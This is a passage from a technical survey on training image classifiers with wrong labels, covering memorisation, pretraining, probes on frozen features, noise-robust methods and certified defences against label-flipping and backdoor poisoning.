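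*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a similar result for a two-layer convolutional network, which learns its own features. Each input has one patch with a pattern shared by its whole class and one random patch. At the end of the first phase of training, the network classifies every training example by its true class, even if its label is wrong. By the time the training loss is close to zero, the network has fitted a fixed share of the wrong labels by using the random patches in those examples. If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, the error on test inputs is then at least 10%. This bound assumes that the test inputs reuse random patches from the training set, as new photographs might repeat a background that the network has linked to a wrong label.

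These results support *early stopping*, which ends training before the second phase, and methods that treat examples with a small loss as probably correctly labeled. But the two phases do not always occur in this order. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks fitted wrong labels sooner than correct ones on arithmetic tasks, and a three-layer network did the same on handwritten digits when each training step used the whole training set.

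*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks trained on CIFAR images memorised annotators' mistakes more easily than artificial errors introduced at the same rate. People tend to mislabel ambiguous images, so the wrong label often matches something in the picture.

Later layers are more prone than earlier ones to memorising wrong labels. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, flipped 25% of the labels on pictures in different styles, trained a 50-layer network and fitted probes to several of its layers. Probes on deeper layers classified better but also fitted more of the wrong labels. Taking features from an earlier layer reduces the damage from wrong labels but does not remove it, and it sacrifices some accuracy.

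### Pretraining on the target images first

A network that already has useful features before it is trained on labels may rely less on memorising them. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) found that pretraining makes classifiers more robust to label noise. Methods that sort correct labels from wrong ones use a partly trained network, which can start memorising errors during that first round of training. To address this, *Contrast to Divide* (Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues, 2021) first learns features without labels, through self-supervised learning, and then runs an existing sorting method.

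In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) left out the sorting to measure the effect of pretraining alone. They replaced a chosen share of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random wrong ones, then trained three copies of an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, on the corrupted labels for ten passes. One copy started from random weights, one from ImageNet weights, and one from weights learned in 100 passes over the CIFAR-10 images with SimCLR, which uses no labels. The table gives their accuracy on correctly labelled test images, averaged over five runs.

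| Wrong training labels | Random weights | ImageNet weights | Pretrained on the target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

With up to 40% label noise, the two kinds of pretraining differ by less than a point. The large advantage of in-domain pretraining appears at 80% noise, a level few real data sets reach. Learning is still possible at that level because the errors are spread over nine classes, so 20% of the examples in a class have the correct label and only about 9% have any given wrong one.

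ImageNet weights beat random ones by 14.5 points at 60% noise and 6.4 points at 80% in the experiments of Szczecina and colleagues, although they conclude that ImageNet weights offer little or no advantage at high noise. The 80% figure is unreliable because its standard deviation across runs is about 7 points. Their network has a modified first layer for small images, which may have put the ImageNet weights at a disadvantage.

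The comparison with random weights has a different weakness, because some of the gain may come from the extra 100 passes through the images. The researchers chose ten passes because overfitting to the original labels began at about that point, but this design usually reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10 with longer training. The extra passes are unlikely to explain the whole gain, however. When the researchers trained for 100 passes on CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels, the network that started from random weights took longer to reach its best accuracy and then overfitted sharply, while the pretrained one did better and overfitted more slowly.

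In-domain pretraining helped less when the label errors were made by people than when they were random. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which annotators got about 40% of the labels wrong, it raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.7%, a gain of 6 points, compared with almost 10 for random errors at the same rate. On CIFAR-100, also with about 40% human errors, it raised accuracy from 43.9% to 47.6%. The smaller benefit is more likely due to the ambiguity of the images people mislabel than to the shorter pretraining in these tests (50 passes instead of 100), since the researchers had found that the benefit levels off after about 50 passes. If a picture of a cat looks like a dog, features learned without labels may also place it near the dogs, and then they do little to counter the wrong label.

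The method also needs enough images. On Clothing-1M, which has about a million pictures with labels collected automatically from the web, 20 passes of in-domain pretraining were enough to beat ImageNet weights. On a set of about 1,500 images for *segmentation*, which assigns a class to every pixel, ImageNet weights did much better than in-domain pretraining alone. Starting from ImageNet weights and then training briefly on the target images without labels did best. Dogfish has 1,800 images, which is closer to this second case, so a network pretrained on other images is the better starting point.

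All the results so far compare starting points for fine-tuning, because the researchers then trained the whole network on the wrong labels. Only the test on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images sorted by land use, also measures how frozen features perform, using a linear probe on DINOv2 features.

| Features | Use of the labels | Correct labels | 40% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Train the whole network | 90.0% | 83.2% |
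| DINOv2 | Linear probe, frozen features | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| DINOv2 | Fine-tune the whole network | 96.8% | 92.9% |
| MAE, trained on the target images | Fine-tune the whole network | 95.7% | 92.2% |
| MSN, trained on the target images | Fine-tune the whole network | 97.6% | 96.2% |

MSN, the best of seven self-supervised methods in this test, matches a partly hidden view of an image with another view. Five of the seven beat the fine-tuned DINOv2 network when 40% of the labels were wrong. With DINOv2, fine-tuning was 2.3 points better than the probe when the labels were correct. When 40% were wrong, it was only 0.4 points better, which is within the variation between runs. The probe, which uses frozen features, lost about half as much accuracy as the fine-tuned network. Experiments on CIFAR-10 show that such a small loss is not typical of probes.

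### Wrong labels on frozen features

In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang fitted probes to the frozen features of three ImageNet networks, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The best of the three was EfficientNet-B0, which computes 1,280 features. With correct labels, its probe classified 88.8% of the test images correctly. With 40% of the labels wrong and the default settings, accuracy fell to 49.0%.

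To find the source of the damage, the researchers reduced the number of features by *principal component analysis*. This method finds the direction in which the features vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. It uses no labels, so wrong ones can't affect it. With about 60 of the 1,280 components, the probe reached 85.0% even though 40% of the labels were wrong.

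The components after the first 60 did little to separate the classes. The first 40 held 98.7% of the variation between class averages, although the first 60 held only 58.6% of the total variation in the features. The rest mostly describe how individual images differ, which is what a classifier needs to memorise a wrong label. With ten classes and 5,000 examples, keeping only 60 components reduces the probe from 12,800 weights to 600.

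Much of the improvement comes from having fewer weights. Projecting the features onto random directions gained 27 points, while projecting them onto the same number of principal components gained 36. The additional nine points come from keeping the directions with the most variation.

The 85.0% figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the number of components using accuracy on the test images. In a fairer comparison, they fitted the probes to 4,000 images with corrupted labels and chose the settings using 1,000 other images with correct labels. The table shows the results at 40% noise.

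| Extractor | Default probe | Fewer components | All features, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.4% | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 58.2% | 71.7% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 50.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |

The best remedy is to keep all the features and tune the penalty on large weights. Ridge regression shows why this resembles dropping components. If $s_k^2$ is the sum of the squared feature values along component $k$, the penalty $\lambda$ multiplies that component's share of the fit to the labels by

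$$\frac{s_k^2}{s_k^2 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 100$, a component with $s_k^2 = 10{,}000$ keeps 99% of its effect, and one with $s_k^2 = 10$ keeps 9%. The penalty suppresses the components that help with memorisation but keeps a little of any useful information they contain. Logistic regression, which the researchers used, has no formula this simple, but its penalty acts similarly.

The default settings would also have led a user to choose the wrong extractor. EfficientNet-B0 was the best of the three with correct labels but the worst with 40% wrong labels, probably because its extra features give the probe more ways to memorise. Tuning the penalty made it the best again, by more than seven points. A fair comparison of extractors on suspect labels therefore needs a separately tuned penalty for each one.

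Cutting components doesn't always help. On CIFAR-100, with the same number of labelled images but 100 classes, using all the components was best at 20% noise, but cutting some gained 1.7 points at 40% and 4.3 points at 60%. All these experiments used random label errors and older kinds of network, so they don't show how much human labelling mistakes would harm a probe on DINOv3 features.

These figures can't be compared directly with those of Szczecina and colleagues, although both studies use CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors. The tuned probe on EfficientNet-B0 reached 85.9%, and the network pretrained on the target images reached 82.8%. But the study that pretrained on the target images used 50,000 training images instead of 4,000, a different network, a different image size and only ten passes through the labels. It also trained the whole network and didn't tune it on correctly labelled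 images for each noise level. Any of these differences could account for the three-point gap. Both studies also tested ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights, which reached 81.9% after fine-tuning and 78.6% with a tuned probe, but they differ in too many other ways to attribute this gap to freezing the weights.

### Choosing settings without clean labels

The tuned probes relied on 1,000 correct labels, which someone with a corrupted data set may not have. Anyone who does have that many should also try fitting a probe to them alone. Anyone who doesn't can still use held-out labels to tune the probe, even if some are wrong, provided the errors are random.

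Suppose there are $K$ classes, and a fraction $\eta$ of the labels has changed to a random other class. A classifier with true accuracy $a$ then agrees with a held-out label with probability

$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\,\frac{\eta}{K-1}.$$

Expected agreement with the noisy labels rises with $a$ as long as $\eta$ is below $(K-1)/K$, so the setting that agrees best with them is also expected to be the most accurate. With ten classes and 40% noise, the default EfficientNet probe would agree with about 32% of the held-out labels and the tuned one with about 52%, a difference that is easy to detect. The tuned probe and the one with fewer components would differ by only one point, which is too small to detect reliably with 1,000 held-out labels. On Dogfish with 5% random errors, a classifier that is right 95% of the time would agree with 90.5% of the held-out labels.

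The argument fails when errors depend on the image. If annotators regularly label one kind of dog as a fish, a classifier that learns their mistake scores higher on held-out labels from the same annotators. The same applies when an attacker chooses which labels to flip.

Checking some labels by hand is safer. A random sample of 200 Dogfish images takes little time to check and provides a clean validation set and an estimate of the error rate. If ten labels are wrong, the rate is about 5%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The sample has to be random because choosing unusually doubtful or easy images would bias the estimate.

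The rest of the time available for checking is better spent on suspicious labels. *Confident learning* flags images whose label disagrees with the class probabilities of a trained classifier. How well it works depends on the features. When Szczecina and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, in-domain pretraining raised the F1 score from 0.85 to 0.90. F1 combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that are flagged. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) describes another method that may help, which uses unlabelled data to track how far a network has memorised wrong labels during training.

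When there are too many labels to check, the training method can reduce the influence of wrong ones. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, tested several such methods on frozen features from medical images, where they report that annotators disagree on 10 to 40% of cases. Their main data set has 25,331 photographs of skin lesions with eight diagnoses. The most common diagnosis has 54 times as many images as the rarest, so they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. The table gives their results with DINOv2 features. In the last column, labels changed only to a similar diagnosis, such as from melanoma to ordinary mole.

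| Classifier | Correct labels | 40% random errors | 40% errors between similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 62.2% | 40.9% | 48.1% |
| Two-layer network | 68.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| Two-layer network with agreement filter | 66.0% | 51.9% | 56.7% |
| Two-layer network with early-learning regularisation | 63.4% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| Co-Teaching | 63.2% | 50.5% | 35.1% |

The agreement filter fits a linear probe to all the labels and keeps only the examples whose label matches the probe's prediction. A small two-layer network trains on those examples, and a second round of filtering selects the examples for the final classifier. With 40% random label errors, this method did 6.5 points better than the plain two-layer network. With correct labels, it did 2.4 points worse, since the filter also discards difficult examples that are correctly labeled.

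In Li and Wang's comparison, selecting examples by lowest loss yielded more correct labels than selecting the same number by agreement. Of the labels chosen by loss, 95.2% were correct, against 82.2% of those chosen by agreement. The advantage was smaller when the errors were between similar classes, and so less random (82.2% against 79.2%). These results count against Li and Wang's argument that, when the features are frozen, the loss on an example is a poor guide to whether its label is correct because the losses of correct and wrong labels overlap by 53 to 61%.

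Selecting training examples by loss can still fail when some classes are rare. Co-Teaching trains two networks, each on the examples that have a low loss in the other. Rare diagnoses have high losses early in training, so the method kept leaving them out. When the label errors were between similar classes, it classified 68% of all images correctly but none from three of the eight diagnoses, including one form of skin cancer. It did not have this problem on a more balanced set of blood-cell images, where it reached 94.1% accuracy.

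The early-learning regularisation of Liu, Razavian and colleagues keeps every example and makes it costly for the network to abandon its early predictions. For each image it stores target probabilities $t_i$, computed from the network's earlier outputs, and adds to the average loss

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \log\bigl(1 - p_i \cdot t_i\bigr),$$

where $p_i$ is now the list of probabilities for all classes. Take a dog with the label "fish" that the network at first recognised as a dog with 90% probability. Switching to 90% "fish" would lower the ordinary loss by about 2.2, but would raise the added term by about $1.5\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above about 1.5, switching no longer pays. The method did best with random errors on the skin images and with both kinds of error on the blood cells, but it cost 5 points on skin images with correct labels.

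None of these methods is an obvious first choice for Dogfish, where the classes are equal in size and perhaps 5% of the labels are wrong. A probe with a well-chosen penalty is simpler, and Li and Wang did not include one in their comparison.

### Frozen and fine-tuned networks with the same errors

A direct test of freezing must use the same network, images and wrong labels with and without freezing. Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the segmentation of satellite and aerial images in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*. They corrupted the labels in ways that occur in real maps, such as low resolution and missing objects, and adjusted the errors so that the corrupted labels had equal quality across error types. They used corrupted validation labels to decide when to stop training early, since a project with noisy training labels rarely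 has clean ones for validation.

They compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of three networks on two data sets, one of burned land and one of land cover in France. The scores are mean intersection over union, which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes.

| Data set and network | Correct labels, fine-tuned | Correct labels, frozen | Wrong labels, fine-tuned | Wrong labels, frozen |
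|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burned land, DINOv3 (satellite) | 77.0 | 74.0 | 55.3 | 60.6 |
| Burned land, DOFA | 85.5 | 79.0 | 66.1 | 60.7 |
| Burned land, TerraMind | 86.3 | 81.6 | 68.5 | 68.2 |
| Land cover, DINOv3 (satellite) | 52.4 | 45.9 | 44.4 | 40.9 |
| Land cover, DOFA | 47.5 | 44.4 | 43.3 | 41.7 |
| Land cover, TerraMind | 40.5 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 34.2 |

The frozen networks started lower in every row. In the paired comparisons, they lost an average of 5.4 fewer points than the fine-tuned networks on burned land and 2.8 fewer on land cover. But they finished ahead in only one row, and that result depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When Saif and colleagues fine-tuned the same DINOv3 network with a third of the original learning rate, it scored 66.2 with wrong labels, compared with 60.6 for the frozen version.

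A smaller drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is better. An untrained network of the same size lost fewer points than the satellite DINOv3 network on both data sets because its accuracy was lower to begin with. Final accuracy matters more to the user, and it was still slightly higher with fine-tuning in most cases. Fine-tuning probably helps less on ordinary photographs like those in Dogfish.

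Label errors barely changed the ranking of the nine networks. The rank correlation between scores with correct labels and scores with wrong labels was 0.93 on burned land and 0.98 on land cover. The large reversal Wang and Zhang saw with default probes is therefore not inevitable, and published results on clean data can help in choosing an extractor for a task with noisy labels.

Saif and colleagues also compared a small clean training set with a large noisy one. With severe errors on burned land, training on a quarter of the images with correct labels scored 14.4 points higher than training on all the images with noisy labels. The result on land cover was unclear. With milder errors of the same type, training on the clean quarter scored 1.3 points lower on burned land and 4.5 points lower on land cover. Two loss functions designed to resist label noise made no clear difference on either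 data set. Discarding all unchecked labels therefore makes sense only when a large share of them is wrong, and the 5% in Dogfish would not be a large share.

### Separating features from labels as a defence

Learning features before using the labels can also defend against some attacks. In a common kind of backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. Ordinary training then links the pattern to that class, because features that detect the pattern help fit the changed labels.

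Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, break this link in three steps:

1. Train the feature extractor on all the images by self-supervised learning, without labels.
2. Freeze it and fit a classifier to all the labels, using a loss that tolerates label noise.
3. Keep the labels that this classifier fits best, discard the others but keep their images, and fine-tune the whole network on the result.

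The first step doesn't reward the network for grouping images by the attacker's pattern. If the attacker adds the pattern to an image of a dog and labels it "fish", the image's features should stay close to those of other dog images. The label then looks like an ordinary labelling error, so the classifier fits it poorly and the third step discards it.

The defence depends on a mismatch between the changed labels and the images, which clean-label poisoning avoids. An attacker who can alter images can also target the self-supervised training, for example by adding a pattern so conspicuous that the network learns to group images by it. The third step adds another risk because it lets the remaining labels, including any wrong ones the filter missed, change the features again.

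## Guaranteeing predictions against flipped labels by smoothing

None of the methods described so far limits what an attacker can do to a single prediction. A probe with a well-tuned penalty may lose little accuracy to random errors and still misclassify a photograph that an attacker targets by flipping a few well-chosen labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues built the first classifier that gives a certificate against flipped labels with every prediction. It is a ridge regression on frozen features, and the form of its predictions also explains why chosen flips are so harmful.

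### Random and chosen flips

Flipping label $i$ moves the ridge score $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$ by $|\alpha_i|$. A random error moves the score by the mean of these weights on average, and may move it towards the correct class. An attacker instead flips the labels that move the score furthest towards the wrong class.

In the earlier example with ten training dogs, ten training fish and $\lambda = 1$, five flips change the prediction for a new dog if all five hit dog labels. If five of the 20 labels flip at random, this happens only 1.6% of the time, whereas an attacker can choose to flip five dog labels. The attacker's advantage over random flips is usually larger in real data, where some labels have much more weight than others.

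If the weights don't depend on the labels, we can easily find the fewest label flips that change a prediction. For an image classified as a dog, we sort the training labels by how much flipping each one lowers the score, then flip them from the largest decrease to the smallest until the score falls below $1/2$. No other set of the same size lowers the score further, so this count is the exact minimum.

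Logistic regression has no such weights. Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked it by repeatedly estimating which label flip would most affect the prediction for a given test image and making that flip. This gives an upper limit on the number of flips needed, since a better attack might need fewer. On Dogfish, flipping at most 23 labels (1.3%) was enough to defeat the classifier on more than 99% of the test images, though the attacker could choose different flips for each image.

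### The fewest flips for any linear classifier

An attacker may not know how the victim trains the classifier. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, assume that the attacker knows only that the classifier is linear. They look for the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also puts the target in the class the attacker wants. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They therefore compute a lower and an upper bound:

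- For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, solve the problem exactly for each part and add up the results. A classifier that suits the whole set can't need fewer changes in any part than the best classifier for that part alone.
- For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target, labelled with the attacker's class, and train a classifier on the enlarged set. If it classifies the target as the attacker wants, the number of original labels it gets wrong is an upper bound.

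In one case, changing two of 1,404 training labels made a linear classifier label a handwritten 0 as a 4. Across 15 data sets, the average upper bound on the number of flips needed to change a prediction ranged from just under 1% of the labels to about 32%. The lower bounds were much less informative, averaging less than one flip on 11 of the 15 data sets. For student essays represented by features from the language model BERT, the average lower bound was 0 flips and the average upper bound was 351, out of 11,678 labels, so the true number could be almost anything in between.

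These bounds also don't carry over to a ridge classifier, because the definition requires a perfect fit to the changed labels. In the example with ten dogs and ten fish, the new dog has the same features as the training dogs, so a linear classifier that fits every label can call it a fish only after all ten dog labels change, whereas ridge regression changes its prediction after five. When there are more features than examples, the definition can instead require fewer label changes than ridge regression does. With Dogfish's 2,048 features, some linear classifier will normally fit all 1,800 original labels and still misclassify any given test image, so no labels need to change. When Gupta and colleagues retrained classifiers on the changed essay labels, the target ended up in the attacker's class only 22% of the time.

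### Smoothing, step by step

*Randomized smoothing* adds random noise to a classifier's input and predicts the most probable answer. It originally protected classifiers against small changes to the image being classified. Rosenfeld and colleagues add the noise to the training labels instead:

1. Compute the features without using the target labels, choose a penalty $\lambda$, and calculate the weights $\alpha_i$ for the new image.
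2. Imagine that every training label flips independently with probability $q$. Each possible outcome is a new set of labels $Y$, for which ridge regression predicts either "dog" or "fish".
3. Predict the class that is more probable over all these outcomes, and call its probability $p$.
4. Calculate a lower bound on $p$.
5. Convert $p$ into a number of flips $r$ that cannot change the majority prediction.

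For step 4, one could draw many random sets of labels and count the votes, but the result would carry some statistical error. The ridge score is a sum of independent terms, so the Chernoff inequality gives a bound that always holds. For an image classified as a dog and any $t > 0$,

$$P\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i Y_i \le \tfrac12\Big) \le e^{t/2} \prod_{i:\,y_i=1}\big(q + (1-q)e^{-t\alpha_i}\big) \prod_{i:\,y_i=0}\big((1-q) + q\,e^{-t\alpha_i}\big).$$

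A computer quickly finds the $t$ that minimizes the right-hand side, and one minus this minimum is the lower bound on $p$. If the bound is too weak to show that either class has a majority, the method still makes a prediction but doesn't guarantee it against any flipped labels.

Step 5 compares two sets of training labels that differ in $r$ places. Random flips turn each set into a probability distribution over possible labels, and the two distributions overlap. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is

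$$r(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

If a prediction has probability $p$ under one distribution, its probability under the other can fall to $1/2$ only if the divergence is at least $-\tfrac12\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)$. The majority prediction therefore stays the same for any change of up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{q}{1-q}} \right\rfloor$$

labels, where the brackets mean rounding down.

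More noise makes the two distributions harder to tell apart, so each changed label uses up less of the allowance. But it also makes the individual predictions less reliable, which lowers $p$.

### The ten dogs and ten fish again

For the new dog in the example, only the ten dog labels count, and the prediction is "dog" if at least six of them survive the noise. With $q = 0.1$, this has probability $p = 0.99837$, and the formula gives

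$$\frac{\log(4 \times 0.99837 \times 0.00163)}{2 \times 0.8 \times \log(0.1/0.9)} \approx \frac{-5.03}{-3.52} \approx 1.43,$$

so it certifies one flip. The majority prediction in fact survives any four. After an attacker flips four dog labels, the probability of "dog" is still 0.66, and a fifth flip lowers it to 0.27.

The table repeats the calculation for other noise levels and adds a tighter conversion from $p$ to $r$, which Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe.

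| Noise $q$ | Probability $p$ | Certified by the formula | Certified by the tighter bound | Flips the majority prediction survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | almost 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The tighter bound uses the worst case directly. Among all rules that predict "dog" with probability $p$, the worst is the one whose mistakes fall on exactly the sets of labels that the attack makes more likely. This bound takes more computing, but Rosenfeld and colleagues found that it certifies about twice as many flips for the same $p$.

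The table uses the exact value of $p$, which is easy to calculate here but not for real data. The Chernoff bound gives only $p \ge 0.983$ for the second row, and the formula then certifies no flips. The guarantee is also weaker because it uses only $p$, so it must hold for every training procedure with the same $p$, including ones that depend heavily on a few labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues criticise smoothing for treating the classifier as a black box in this way, which they say makes its guarantees overly cautious. They developed the first exact polynomial-time certificate for neural networks against label flips.

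When $q$ is very small, the formula can certify only about half the flips that a prediction survives. If it takes $m$ flips to change the ridge prediction, the probability of an error under the noise is roughly proportional to $q^m$. The numerator is then about $m\log q$ and the denominator about $2\log q$, so the formula certifies about $m/2$ flips.

Very small values of $q$ matter because they gave the best results on Dogfish. With 1,800 labels and $q = 0.0001$, there is an 84% chance that no label flips, so the majority prediction is always the same as the ordinary ridge prediction. Smoothing then only provides a guarantee for the ridge classifier, without changing it. If $\lambda$ is fixed, sorting the labels by weight gives the exact number of flips each of the classifier's predictions can withstand, which is never smaller than the number smoothing certifies.

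Rosenfeld and colleagues use flipping labels in order of weight only as an attack on their own classifier. On handwritten digits, accuracy under this attack was within ten percentage points of certified accuracy, and they also report a close match on Dogfish. For ridge regression, the direct count is simpler and at least as strong. Smoothing is more useful for classifiers that lack a formula like ridge regression's, although the user must then estimate $p$ by training on many random sets of labels.

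### Results for different kinds of features

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested smoothing on five tasks, using features from a different source for each. The table gives certified accuracy at the noise level that worked best against 100 flips.

| Task | Training labels | Source of the features | Certified at 1 flip | Certified at 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | Network trained on the other eight digits | 94.0% | 89.2% |
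| Dogfish | 1,800 | ImageNet network trained without dogs or fish | 89.5% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | SimCLR on the training images | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| All ten handwritten digits | 60,000 | 30 independent components of the pixels | 56.9% | 52.1% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | Averaged word vectors | 62.8% | 53.9% |

The independent components come from a technique that rewrites the pixels as a short list of statistically independent numbers, without using labels. The rows are hard to compare directly because the tasks differ in how many classes and how many labels they have. A classifier that always gives the same answer is unaffected by label flips, and it scores about 50% on the two-class tasks but about 10% on CIFAR-10 and the ten digits. One hundred flips are 5.6% of the Dogfish labels but 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 labels.

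The results were best for 1s and 7s. With heavier noise ($q = 0.475$), the classifier kept 63.8% certified accuracy at 2,000 flips, or 15% of the labels. The same number of flips could reduce an undefended network's accuracy to below 1%. However, the heavier noise lowered certified accuracy at a single flip to only 72.9%.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips and stayed above chance up to 427, just under 1% of the labels. Self-supervised features can support a useful certificate in a task with ten classes. Results were weakest, relative to the number of classes, on film reviews. The classifier was right on about 79% of reviews but could certify only 62.8% against one flip. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that most words in a review have nothing to do with whether it is favourable, so averaging the word vectors gives noisy features. They expect better text features to help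 considerably.

On Dogfish, the smoothed classifier certified 81.3% of test images at 23 label flips, which were enough to defeat the undefended classifier on more than 99% of images. This comparison overstates the benefit of smoothing. The undefended classifier was a logistic regression on a different network's features, while the smoothed one used ridge regression on a reduced number of features. With $q = 0.0001$, smoothing doesn't change the ridge predictions, so the greater robustness must come from the features, the reduction in their number and the ridge penalty.

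Without the penalty, the classifier for 1s and 7s was almost 100% accurate on unchanged labels, but its certified accuracy was much lower. Rosenfeld and colleagues saw little effect from the penalty in the tasks with more than two classes, and suspect that their rule for setting it was inaccurate there.

A second Dogfish experiment gives the best evidence of how the choice of features affects certified accuracy, because it changes only the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues replaced the ImageNet network's features with patterns learned from unlabelled patches of the Dogfish images. Certified accuracy was lower, though they still call it reasonable. The patch method is old, so the gap probably overstates the disadvantage of learning features without labels. Features from a modern self-supervised network such as DINOv3 would be a fairer comparison, and would also be independent of the Dogfish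 labels.

### Conditions for the guarantee

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, and it is useful only if the user can bound the number of changed labels. If a hand-checked random sample suggests that about 5% of the Dogfish labels are wrong, the certificate has to cover at least 90 flips. Certified accuracy is 62.3% at 75 flips and 51.7% at 100, so at 90 it lies between these figures, which is little better than always answering "dog". To allow for uncertainty in the sample, the limit should be nearer 150 flips, where certified accuracy is 32.7%.

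Certified accuracy assumes that an attacker can choose different labels to flip for each test image. The classifier fails to correctly certify 18.7% of Dogfish images at 23 flips, but some of these are ordinary mistakes, and no single set of 23 flips would necessarily change all the others. The 18.7% figure therefore overstates the damage one attack would do to the whole test set. Certified accuracy is the right measure for someone who cares about each decision, such as whether a particular applicant gets a loan.

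The proof compares two label sets that go through the same calculation, so the features must not depend on the target labels. Fine-tuning on those labels breaks this condition, and so does using them to choose an extractor or layer.

The published method breaks a similar condition through its penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues set

$$\lambda = (1+q)\,\frac{\hat\sigma^2 k}{2n}\,\kappa, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\lVert y - X\hat\beta\rVert^2}{n-k},$$

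where $k$ is the number of features, $\hat\beta$ holds the weights fitted without a penalty, and $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the features vary. The method calculates $\lambda$ once from the possibly changed labels and then treats it as fixed, so the published certificates strictly hold only for attacks that leave $\lambda$ unchanged.

Flipped labels can sometimes change $\lambda$ substantially. Flipping $r$ labels can move $\hat\sigma$ by up to $\sqrt{r/(n-k)}$. With 1,800 labels, 100 features and 23 flips, this limit is 0.116. If $\hat\sigma$ was 0.2 before the attack, it could rise to 0.316, making $\lambda$ 2.5 times as large. An attacker may not be able to reach this limit with the flips that most harm the prediction, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

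The simplest remedy is to set $\lambda$ before looking at the target labels, for example to a value that worked well on a related task with trustworthy labels. Another remedy is to recalculate $\lambda$ for every random draw in step 2. The smoothing proof covers this procedure, but the score is then no longer a simple weighted sum of labels, so the Chernoff bound doesn't apply and the user has to estimate $p$ by sampling.

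The guarantee also requires the training images to be unchanged, because the ridge regression weights $\alpha_i$ depend on every training image. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their method also defends against clean-label poisoning, since altering an image until its features no longer match its label is equivalent to changing the label, but this equivalence doesn't hold for ridge regression. In the example with ten dogs and ten fish, suppose an attacker alters one fish image so that its features become $(10, 0)$ and leaves its label alone. The new dog's score falls from $10/11$ to $10/111$, and the prediction changes to fish. Changing the prediction by flipping labels alone would take five flips. Scaling all features to the same length would prevent this particular attack, but it wouldn't extend the certificate to altered images.

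### Certifying changes to images and labels together

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends smoothing to attackers who change both training images and their labels. The user separately sets how many training examples the attacker may alter, how far each image may change and whether labels may change. The framework also limits changes to the test image, so the certificate can cover backdoors.

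Rose and Oprea's method trains many models, each on a small random sample of the training examples, and takes a majority vote. It can also add noise to the images and labels in each sample. It certifies a prediction by bounding how much the attack can change the distribution of these samples. The bound uses *f-divergences*, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Some f-divergences give the strongest certificate possible from vote shares alone. Rose and Oprea call the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues efficient but loose by comparison.

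Without added noise, the certificate is simple. Suppose each model trains on $k$ examples drawn with replacement from $n$, and the attacker may change $m$ of the $n$ in any way. The prediction is safe if the gap between the vote shares of the top two classes is larger than

$$2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^k\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a sample contains at least one changed example. If 18 examples are changed in a data set the size of Dogfish, and each sample contains 30 examples, this probability is 26%. The winning class then needs more than 76% of the vote. Even with a unanimous vote, the guarantee covers at most 41 changed examples, but the attacker may replace both the image and the label of each.

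Adding noise to the images can help when the attacker can make only small changes, because the noise may hide them. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Rose and Oprea could certify predictions against many more changed examples when each image's change was limited to a length of 1 than when changes were unlimited. At a length of 2, this advantage almost disappeared.

Adding noise to the labels helped only in the two-class tasks. On 1s and 7s, combining it with strong image noise certified predictions against changes to up to 3.5% of the training set. On the ten-class tasks, adding label noise did not improve on sampling alone. Rose and Oprea explain that an image can lose some information and still be recognisable, while a wrong label removes the only guidance the example provides.

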